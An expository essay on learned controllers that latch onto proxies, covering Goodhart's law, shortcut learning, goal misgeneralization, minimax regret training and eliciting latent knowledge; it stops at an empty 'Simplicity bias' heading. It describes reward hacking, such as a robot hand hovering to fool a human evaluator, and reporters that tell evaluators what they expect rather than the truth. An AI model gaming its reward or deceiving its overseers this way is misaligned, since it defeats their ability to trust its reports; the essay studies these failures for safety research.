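# When a trained control follows a proxy instead of the condition it was meant to enforce

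## What it means for a trained control to follow a proxy

A thermostat switches a heater on and off to keep its sensor's reading near a chosen temperature. In most rooms this also keeps the rest of the air near that temperature, because the air around the sensor is about as warm as the air elsewhere. But the room can get too cold or too warm even when no part is broken. If somebody puts a lamp under the sensor, the heater stays off while the far end of the room goes cold. If the sensor hangs in a draught, the heater keeps running in a room that is already too warm.

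Machine learning produces controls for conditions that are much harder to measure than temperature. A language model (a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) should refuse some requests and answer others. A driving system should brake when someone is in the road. A *trained control*, or *controller*, is a learned system that determines when an action, block, reward or behaviour applies. The *intended condition* is the situation in which the designers want it to act. A *proxy* is a feature or measure that accompanies the intended condition, or the designers' goal, but is not the same thing, as the sensor reading accompanies the warmth of the room.

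A controller that follows a proxy can fail in two ways. In a *false trigger*, it acts because the proxy is present, even though the intended condition is absent, as when a heater runs in a warm room. In a *missed case*, it fails to act because the proxy is absent, even though the intended condition is present, as when a heater stays off in a cold room.

An engineer chose the thermostat's sensor, and anyone can see where it is. A learned system differs in that training determines which features of the input its output depends on, and nobody records which ones they are. People often find out only from the system's errors, if they notice them.

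### How developers train a control

Most of these controllers are neural networks, which are large formulas that use adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs score well on a set of examples, called the training data. The training method determines how the outputs are scored.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers take a network that has already learned general skills and train it further on pairs of an input and the output they want. For a control on refusals, the inputs would be requests, and the wanted output, or label, would be a refusal for some and an answer for others. *Imitation learning* uses the same method to train behavior. Developers record what is in view and what an expert, such as a driver, does at each moment, but the recording doesn't include the reasons for actions such as braking. They then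 train a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) to predict the expert's action.

*Reinforcement learning* does without an expert's answers. The system acts, a number called the *reward* comes back, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In the notation that Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use, the quantity to maximise is the average over many runs of

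G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers' purpose affects that sum only through R. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that developers must log measures of the real task separately from the training reward, because the policy optimises the reward they implemented rather than the one they intended.

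A programmer can write the reward by hand. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes rewards that come from human feedback, AI feedback, and, for mathematics and code, automatic checkers of the final result. Human feedback is typically supplied through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. An *AI judge* is a language model whose verdict serves as the reward for training another model.

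A *probe* is a small, simple classifier that developers train on a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its output. If those numbers differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests, a probe can use them alone to flag harmful requests. But it can also learn some other difference between the two sets of requests, so it is as exposed to proxies as any larger controller.

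All these methods fit a system to the cases in its training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use. It can come from outside, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company starts selling a product in a new country. Training can also cause it. Karwowski and colleagues point out that optimising a policy against a learned reward model amounts to a distribution shift, so a reward model that was accurate on its own training data may still steer the policy badly.

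### A controller with 95.6% accuracy

Suppose developers fine-tune a controller to block requests for some dangerous kind of help. In their training data, every request that meets the intended condition contains a certain phrase, and no other request contains it. Blocking every request with the phrase scores 100%, and so does the rule the developers wanted. Both rules would also score 100% on a fresh test set from the same source, so the usual check before release would not show which one the controller had learned.

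In use, the controller receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 meet the condition. The phrase appears in 60 of those 100 and in 400 harmless requests.

| | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Condition does not hold | 400 | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Total | 460 | 9,540 | 10,000 |

A controller that follows the phrase acts 460 times and is right 60 times, or 13% of the time. It produces 400 false triggers (called over-refusal in a language model that declines requests) and misses 40 cases. Yet its accuracy, the share of all requests that it handles correctly, is 95.6%, because it correctly takes no action on the 9,500 harmless requests without the phrase. A controller that never acts would be right 9,900 times, for an accuracy of 99%. When the intended condition is rare, accuracy mostly reflects easy cases that any sensible rule would get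 right.

The phrase is still useful evidence. A request that contains it meets the condition 13% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for a request without it. The phrase would be a decent reason to look more closely at a request, but it is a bad reason to block one.

All the errors are among the 440 requests where following the phrase and following the condition require different actions. The training data contained no requests of this kind, which are called *distinguishing cases*.

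### Goodhart's law

Nobody in that example tried to fool the controller. This matters because people discussing proxies usually turn first to Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about how people respond to control.

In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by a monetary aggregate, a measure of the total money in the economy, because they could not control inflation directly but hoped to control the aggregate. Britain changed its system in 1971. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England in 1975, called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney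 that year, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Goodhart thought some weakening was natural, given the oil shock, the inflation and the property boom and bust of those years. He found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. Most retellings omit this distinction, but the law is about the additional weakening among targets. Some of it may have come from how governments chose the targets, since anyone who picks the best-looking of several noisy relationships should expect it to look worse afterwards. Goodhart's own explanation is that a change of control changes the behaviour of the people being controlled,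 who now have a reason to meet the target. He adds that the authorities also have a reason to show success, and may hold back when they notice manipulation.

The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is a study of audit in British universities. She was building on a chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her wording is easier to apply to other fields than Goodhart's, but it is vaguer because it omits the pressure that makes the measure fail. Much of the loose use of the law probably comes from her version.

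### Four places where a proxy can enter

A proxy can replace the designers' intended condition in the written objective, the labels, or the rule that a system learns from correct labels. It can also do so later, when whatever the system controls adapts.

The written objective can itself be a proxy. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Flipping the red block over also raises its bottom face and is easier than stacking it, so the arm learned to flip it. A fuller reward would have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, requirements that are obvious once stated but easy to leave out.

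Learning the reward from human judgements avoids having to specify it by hand, but the judgements have to be right. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. The evaluator could judge only how the scene looked from one angle. Supervised training can have the same problem. An annotator with several hundred requests to get through may start flagging everything that mentions poison, and training then rewards the network for reproducing those labels, including the mistaken ones.

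*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. The labels could be at fault, if the raters liked long answers for their length. But the raters may have judged well, and the good answers in their sample happened to be longer. The reward model would then have learned the wrong rule from correct labels.

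*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule of this kind a *shortcut*. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort such pictures correctly: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance on pictures that broke it. As the paper defines it, a shortcut works on the training data and, unlike memorising, also works on test data from the same source, but it fails on data that differ systematically.

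The same paper describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that were new to it. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, this let it predict pneumonia reasonably well using little information about the lungs. It therefore risked false triggers for healthy patients at hospitals with many pneumonia cases and missed cases at hospitals with few.

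The objective, the labels and the learned rule can all be sound at release, but the people or systems under control can adapt afterwards. As Alison Wolf put it in a talk on educational assessment, "People, unlike beams, do not simply lie there when they are being measured". Goodhart returned to this case much later, with Hennessy, in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*. The paper assumes clean training data and future agents who can alter their own inputs at a known cost, and it calculates how inaccurate the predictions of a common family of statistical models then become. For some kinds of cost, it also derives a remedy, which is to score each candidate rule on the training data as people would have altered it in response to that rule.

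In the example of the 10,000 requests, people who want the dangerous help would adapt by dropping the phrase once they learn that it gets them blocked. The people behind the 400 harmless requests don't know there is a filter, so they would keep using the phrase. If correct blocks fall from 60 to 10, the controller blocks 410 requests, and only about 2% of those blocks are correct. Its accuracy falls from 95.6% to 95.1%, a change that would look like noise on most monitoring charts.

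### What Goodhart's law covers

Adaptation is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. A relationship held, somebody used it for control, and the use destroyed it.

The law also applies to flawed objectives and flawed labels once a system trains hard against them, because the learner then puts pressure on the proxy. When a red block is moved in ordinary ways, a high bottom face may be a fair sign that the block has been stacked. It stops being one when training searches for the easiest way to raise the bottom face. The law doesn't cover a supervised network that merely copies an annotator's mistakes, because the labels were as wrong at the start of training as at the end.

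Karwowski and colleagues use a stricter definition that counts only cases in which optimising the proxy first improves the true objective and later harms it. An arm that went straight to flipping blocks would not qualify. *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows a broader scheme with four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first requires only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the true objective, and somebody selecting on the proxy.

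Shortcuts can arise without anyone putting pressure on the measure. No hospital moved its metal tokens to mislead a classifier, and no patient stood to gain from it. The link between token and prevalence stayed the same in the hospitals that had supplied the training scans, but it did not extend to the others.

The relationship between the phrase and dangerous requests depends on what people send, so fitting a network to old requests does not change it. One could still count every shortcut as a case of Goodhart's law, because training is a kind of pressure that targets accuracy on the training data, and that accuracy does become a poor guide to accuracy in use. But this applies the law to training accuracy, not to the phrase. The difference matters in practice because developers can counter a shortcut by adding distinguishing cases to the training data, and any benefit should last as long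 as the kinds of requests people send stay the same. If people adapt to the control, the new data start to become outdated once those people work out the new rule.

### Specification gaming, shortcuts and goal misgeneralization

The Lego arm is a case of *specification gaming*, also called *reward hacking*, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They also count the hovering hand as specification gaming, so the term covers both the written objective and the labels.

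*Goal misgeneralization* is related to the shortcut. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term in *Goal Misgeneralization* for a system that received correct feedback throughout training and remains capable in a new situation, but behaves there as though it were pursuing a different goal. Their main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it could not know in advance. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and accumulated negative reward, even though it received the reward as an input and could have used it to change course.

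Not every failure in a new situation counts as goal misgeneralization. When the researchers flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they class as a failure of capability. This failure also did less harm, since an agent that stands still or moves at random in this world usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while one that skilfully follows the wrong leader ends far below zero. The definition requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little prompting or further training would bring the behaviour out. It doesn't assume that the system represents a goal internally or desires anything. For a filter that reacts to a phrase, "shortcut" is the better word, because talk of goals adds little. "Goal misgeneralization" becomes useful when the learned rule organises a long chain of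 competent actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, an agent that was rewarded only for getting a coin learned to head for the end of the level, where the coin had always been.

One can tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by asking what reward the bad behaviour would have received in training. The flipped block earns a high reward, so the reward is at fault. Following the wrong bot earns a negative one, so the reward was sound and the agent learned the wrong thing from it. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a similar check into a set of small test worlds, each with a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers actually want. A failure is a specification problem if the reward differs from the hidden score, and a robustness problem if the two agree. Real systems can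 have both problems at once. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly from even that goal, in which case correcting the reward removes only one of the two faults.

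## Why training data may not separate the proxy from the intended condition

Correct rewards could not steer the agent in the sphere world away from following the bot, because following it and doing the task were the same behaviour during training.

In machine learning, this situation is called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source as the training data, set aside for testing). The paper shows that these predictors can behave very differently in use, though developers often treat them as equivalent. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

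### The cheese maze

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies the problem with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. Each *level* is one maze with its own walls, starting point and cheese position. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted a little for every step, so a mouse 20 steps away can earn about 0.98. In nearly all training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns exactly as much as going to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that walks to the corner and stays there earns nothing.

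A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal (reach the corner) is also best for the true goal (reach the cheese), so training in it never discourages heading for the corner. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C. The definition requires only one such policy because another could be best for the proxy goal and still lose little true reward, for example by touching the corner first and then fetching the cheese.

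Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β of those in use. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1. A policy counts as a success in training if its average reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. The tolerance is included because real training has limited computing power and stops short of the optimum.

### How a proxy-following policy passes training

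Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy passes training and then pursues the proxy goal in use, losing more than βC in average reward. An example is a policy that heads for the corner in every level and ignores the cheese. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, since the best route to the corner is also the best route to the cheese. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, since total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. These levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε when α ≤ ε.

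In use, the policy loses more than C in each distinguishing level, and these now make up a share β. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8:

- loss in training ≤ α × 1 = 0.01, which is less than ε = 0.02
- loss in use > β × C = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The policy and its loss in a typical distinguishing level are the same in both lines; only the mix of levels has changed. More distinguishing levels in training would help. A policy that loses more than 0.8 in each of them loses more than 0.8α on average, so it exceeds a tolerance of 0.02 once α reaches 2.5%. A policy that follows the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels could still stay within the tolerance.

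In the earlier example of the filter that blocks a phrase, α was 0, so the phrase rule would have passed even if training had reached the exact optimum. The filter's accuracy in use still looked good because β was only 0.044.

### What settles the choice when the reward does not

The theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents behave when their training reward is consistent with more than one goal. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze, then trained most of them again with a second goal object. Each training maze held one object. The test mazes held two, in 276 pairings, and they recorded which object each agent reached first.

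The training reward did not constrain these choices, yet they were predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores on some of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal object lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A developer who inspects only the latest round of training data therefore misses part of what determines behaviour in new cases.

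In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open language model, Gemma 3 1B, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt starts with the label "Distribution: A" and refuses if it starts with "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on label A questions alone, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on the same new questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 with label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 with label B.

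The model was still able to answer, since the questions were identical. A policy that answered under both labels would have received as much reward in this training as Alice did, but the first stage had not produced one. Barzdukas and colleagues analyze a simplified mathematical version in which the component policies are fixed and training changes only their weights. They prove that the weight of every policy with less than the maximum training reward shrinks toward zero. If two policies tie for the maximum, the one that started with more weight steadily increases its lead, so the starting point can decide between policies with equal reward.

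They also built a version with years as labels. Training on 2025 tasks improved performance on those tasks but left it poor on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed performance on those tasks but still did not improve it on 2027 tasks. This is a problem for anyone who plans to correct a controller by retraining it on each new batch of cases. The researchers planted these conditional policies and do not expect natural failures to look much like them. The experiment shows that the pattern can occur, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

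### Training against the worst mix of cases

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels, so reward lost in rare levels barely lowers that average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead propose *minimax regret* training, which looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the worst mix of levels for that policy. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the policy earns.

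This rules out the corner policy, because the adversary would put all the weight on distinguishing levels, where that policy's regret is above 0.8, or 40 times the tolerance in the example. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can do the best thing in every level and have a regret of 0 under any mix. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε under the worst mix, and therefore under whatever mix turns up in use. This guarantee holds for any α, and developers do not need to know what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that stays within ε of the best under every mix must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

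The adversary selects mazes for high regret, not just low reward, because an adversary that minimises reward can pick mazes that teach the agent nothing, with walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese. When the researchers tried minimising reward, such mazes filled around 80% of the adversary's store for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the levels that the ordinary corner-cheese generator produced. The agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has a regret of 0, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that selects for regret gains nothing by choosing it.

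The guarantee weakens if the controller cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical but require different actions. No policy can be best in both, so some regret is unavoidable. Once the regret in use is below that worst-case level, the training objective does not reward reducing it further. Many real controls have this limitation. For example, a request filter receives the text of a request but not what the sender means to do with the answer.

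### The grid-world experiments

No one can search every possible mix of levels, so practical methods approximate the adversary with a program that stores levels and trains the agent on those with the highest estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. One, a form of prioritized level replay, can only store levels that the ordinary level generator has produced. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. They compared both with domain randomization, the standard method, which draws new levels from a fixed mix.

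The researchers used three grid worlds. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese lay on a dish in most training levels but was usually apart from it in the test levels. In the third, the mouse needed one key per chest and earned reward only for opening chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key was sensible. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that had learned to value keys would waste time collecting them. The share α ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, plus runs at 0 and 1. Training lasted 200 million steps in the first two worlds and 400 million in the third.

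With domain randomization, the agents followed the proxy in the corner and key worlds until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The failing agents were still competent, earning high reward in non-distinguishing levels and going efficiently to the corner or the dish in the test levels. In earlier work on the game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level, moving the coin in 2% of training levels prevented the failure.

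The regret-based methods generally needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner world, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, because the adversary found those levels and made them much more common in training than they would have been by chance. ACCEL generalised correctly in all three worlds at every positive α, down to 1 in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the exact maximum reward for each level. They computed that number by solving the maze, but developers rarely have it for a real task.

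Longer training helped in some cases. In the dish world with α at 1 in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps, as expected if more training lowers ε. At smaller values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it to the level most regret-based methods reached within 200 million.

The theorem doesn't account for how prominent the proxy is, but prominence made a large difference in the dish world. The researchers had encoded the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese's in only one. When they encoded the dish in one layer too, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small α. The extra layers had made the dish easier to pick up on without changing the reward in any level.

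The regret-based methods failed in three kinds of cases:

- **Very rare distinguishing levels.** Except for ACCEL with exact regret, each method had a share α below which the agent followed the proxy again. The adversary cannot train on levels it has never come across.
- **No distinguishing levels at all.** With α at 0, both methods failed in their standard form, since the edits in the main experiments could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels anyway.
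- **Bad estimates of regret.** Without the exact figure, the adversary took the highest reward any run had so far earned in a level as the best possible. In key-world levels with few chests, the agent seldom earned a high reward by luck, so the estimate was too low and the most useful levels seemed to have little regret. Here ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

Even the successful agents had blind spots, particular cheese positions that they handled badly.

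Both the theorem and the experiments assume that developers can train on distinguishing cases once they find them, and that the reward in those cases is correct. A maze program meets both assumptions easily, since it can put the cheese anywhere and always has its exact location. For the request filter, a generator would have to produce harmless requests that contain the phrase and dangerous ones that lack it, and somebody would have to label both kinds correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such corner cases. If they are, an adversary that searches for high-regret cases will find the errors, and training will concentrate on them.

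### What robustness to many shifts requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a version of the claim that a controller which copes with enough different shifts must have understood its situation, but not that it has stopped relying on proxies. They consider an agent that makes a single decision from partial information. They change the environment by intervening on its variables, for instance by fixing a value, moving it by some amount or adding noise, and they tell the agent which change has occurred. If the agent's decisions are optimal under all such changes and mixtures of them, then for almost all environments those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of every variable that affects its success, including which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

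The proof works by querying the agent for its decision under a mixture of two interventions and varying the proportions until the best decision changes. Each switching point gives an equation for the probabilities in the environment, and enough of these equations determine the whole causal model. If the agent's regret is always at most a small δ, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow linearly in δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can compute decisions with low regret. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a similar result for agents that can take on many new goals rather than new environments.

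Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To assess risk well there without starting over, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms, not just the correlations from the old ward.

A large set of feature-label pairs establishes how often each combination occurs, but it usually doesn't establish the causal structure, which determines what happens after a shift. The pneumonia classifier's training scans, for instance, don't show whether patients' risk would change if the hospitals exchanged their metal tokens. If the data leave the causal structure undetermined, no algorithm can guarantee good decisions under every shift whose effects depend on it, unless it also has data from changed conditions or some further assumption.

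The theorem requires robustness to a very large set of shifts, and it applies only to decisions that do not alter the environment, such as classifications. More important here, it takes the agent's goal as given. A mouse with a perfect model of the maze, including where the cheese is, can still go to the corner, and it would get there faster than a mouse with a worse model.

### When nobody can score the distinguishing cases

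A system with a good model of the world may have information that its developers lack and would like to get by asking. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a system that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The system's internal prediction may include the tampering even though nobody can see it on the screen. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training such a system to report the information it has.

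Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in ordinary training. One reports what the system's own model of the world contains. The other works out what a human judge would conclude from the visible evidence and reports that. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind an *evaluation simulator*. It proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct. The paper defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model, so an honest system can still be mistaken.

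One example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels that a human engineer supplies. If every label in the training set is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward on every example. The two rules give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training set contains no such code.

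Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every situation available for training. In the maze example, this is the case where α is 0. The problem therefore does not come from imperfect optimisation, and longer training would not remove it.

The proof assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in the training situations but makes some elsewhere. In training, rewarding true answers is then the same as rewarding agreement with the evaluator. An agent that always agrees with the evaluator, in training and elsewhere, is therefore optimal by the developers' standard in every training situation. If the training method is *indifferent* between agents that are optimal in training, meaning that for all the developers know it could return any of them, then it could return this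 one.

Adding the hard cases to the training set may not help, because the same evaluator has to score them. Friedl and colleagues show that it makes matters worse if the evaluator's mistakes are *learnable*, meaning that the agent can predict them from what it sees. An honest answer then loses reward whenever the evaluator is predictably wrong, so every agent that is fully optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. An engineer who mislabels one program in fifty by accident is less dangerous than one who always misses the same kind of bug. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera exploited a predictable mistake.

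Minimax regret training does not solve this problem. It needs a correct reward in the cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended condition, and the evaluator gets those cases wrong. The honest reporter is therefore the one with high regret under the evaluator's scores.

### What the impossibility theorem leaves possible

The word "impossibility" in the title is stronger than the result. "With certainty" means that developers cannot use the feedback to rule out the evaluation simulator. The theorem assigns no probability to that outcome, and it would hold even if 999 in 1,000 training runs produced an honest reporter. The proof relies mostly on the condition that the method be indifferent. If developers had good grounds to think that their algorithm favours honest reporting, perhaps because honesty is the simpler rule to learn, the theorem would not apply. Nobody has established such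 grounds in general, and simplicity could also favour the simulator if the evaluator's judgements are easy to predict.

Friedl and colleagues make the developers' task easier by assuming that humans and the system divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. Without that assumption, it is not obvious what an honest answer would be.

Developers can also improve the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which astronomers had only inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the code example, developers could plant subtle bugs, so they would know the right label without having to spot the bug. That rules out a reporter that imitates the unaided engineer, but not one that imitates an engineer who knows about the planted bugs. Such a reporter would still fail to report bugs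 that nobody planted.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses the same idea to train a second, honest persona in a language model. If someone who sees only the model's output could have written the training data, the persona's easiest strategy would be to imitate that reviewer. So the model that writes the data sees two sets of instructions, one biased and one not, and knows which answer came from which. The persona can then no longer fit the data by imitating a reviewer who lacks this information, but it can still do so by imitating one who has it, so the method reduces the ambiguity without removing it.

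Developers could instead use feedback that does not depend on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal computations and are not covered by their theorem. There is some reason to expect these computations to contain useful information. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that probes can find traces of the truth in a model's activations without labels. But developers who fit a probe only to cases they can check themselves face the same ambiguity about what it has learned to detect.

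*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* deals only with behaviour. Its method trains the model with information about how good the oversight is, across a range from weak to strong. In use, the model is asked for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model learns how answers should change as oversight improves and continues the trend. But because training never includes an ideal evaluator, the model could instead continue the trend only as far as answers that would satisfy a somewhat better engineer.

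## Why learned controllers settle on the easier cue

A network's choice of cue depends on how well the cue predicts the right action and how easily the network can extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls the first property *predictivity* and the second *availability*. For instance, a background that fills most of a photograph is more available than the small bird in front of it.

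### Two features that fit equally well

Suppose a controller should output y, which is +1 if it should act and −1 if it should not. It receives a number u that measures the intended condition and a number v that measures a proxy on a larger scale. In the training data, u always equals y and v always equals 3y. The controller outputs w₁u + w₂v, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ to reduce the average squared error.

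Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only the condition, and the pair (0, ⅓) uses only the proxy. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts here with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes each one in proportion to how much the change reduces the error. If e = 1 − w₁ − 3w₂ is the remaining shortfall, a step of size η adds 2ηe to w₁ and 6ηe to w₂. With η = 0.01, training on cases where y = 1 and y = −1 goes like this:

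| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Size of u's contribution | Size of v's contribution | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.036 | 0.324 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.268 | 0.089 | 0.804 | 0.107 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The proxy ends up with nine times the condition's influence on the output because its weight and its magnitude are both three times as large. If the condition holds but the proxy points the other way (u = 1, v = −3), the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the controller misses the case. With the signs reversed (u = −1, v = 3), the output is +0.8, and the controller triggers falsely. But v carries no more information than u, and dividing v by nine before training would have given u nine times the influence of v.

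Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give the general rule for linear models. When training starts from zero weights, the first change to each weight is proportional to the covariance between its feature and the label, so multiplying a feature's scale makes its weight grow faster by about the same factor. Something similar happens with images in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which uses handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour accounts for more of the variation between the images than the digits' shapes do, and networks learn it early in training.

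The worked example is a special case because u and v are perfect copies apart from scale. If each had its own noise, one pair of weights would give the lowest error, and a linear controller would reach it after enough training, whatever their scales. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had little bias on data of this kind, but one hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce a clear bias towards the more available feature.

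Using several approximations, they also derive a rule for wide two-layer networks. The output responds more to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. So a cue that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

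*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that linear networks can still go wrong if most of the training examples share the proxy. Suppose two groups of examples have average features that point in unrelated directions, with 95% of the data in one group and 5% in the other. If the averages have length 1 and the variance within each group is 1, the paper's formula gives the large group's feature a weight of 0.49 and the small group's a weight of 0.05. If the variance is only 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. When the variance is high, relying on a feature adds error, and the small group has too few examples to offset it. The problem can persist even with training methods that limit how confident the outputs become, which earlier researchers had proposed as a remedy.

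### Simplicity bias

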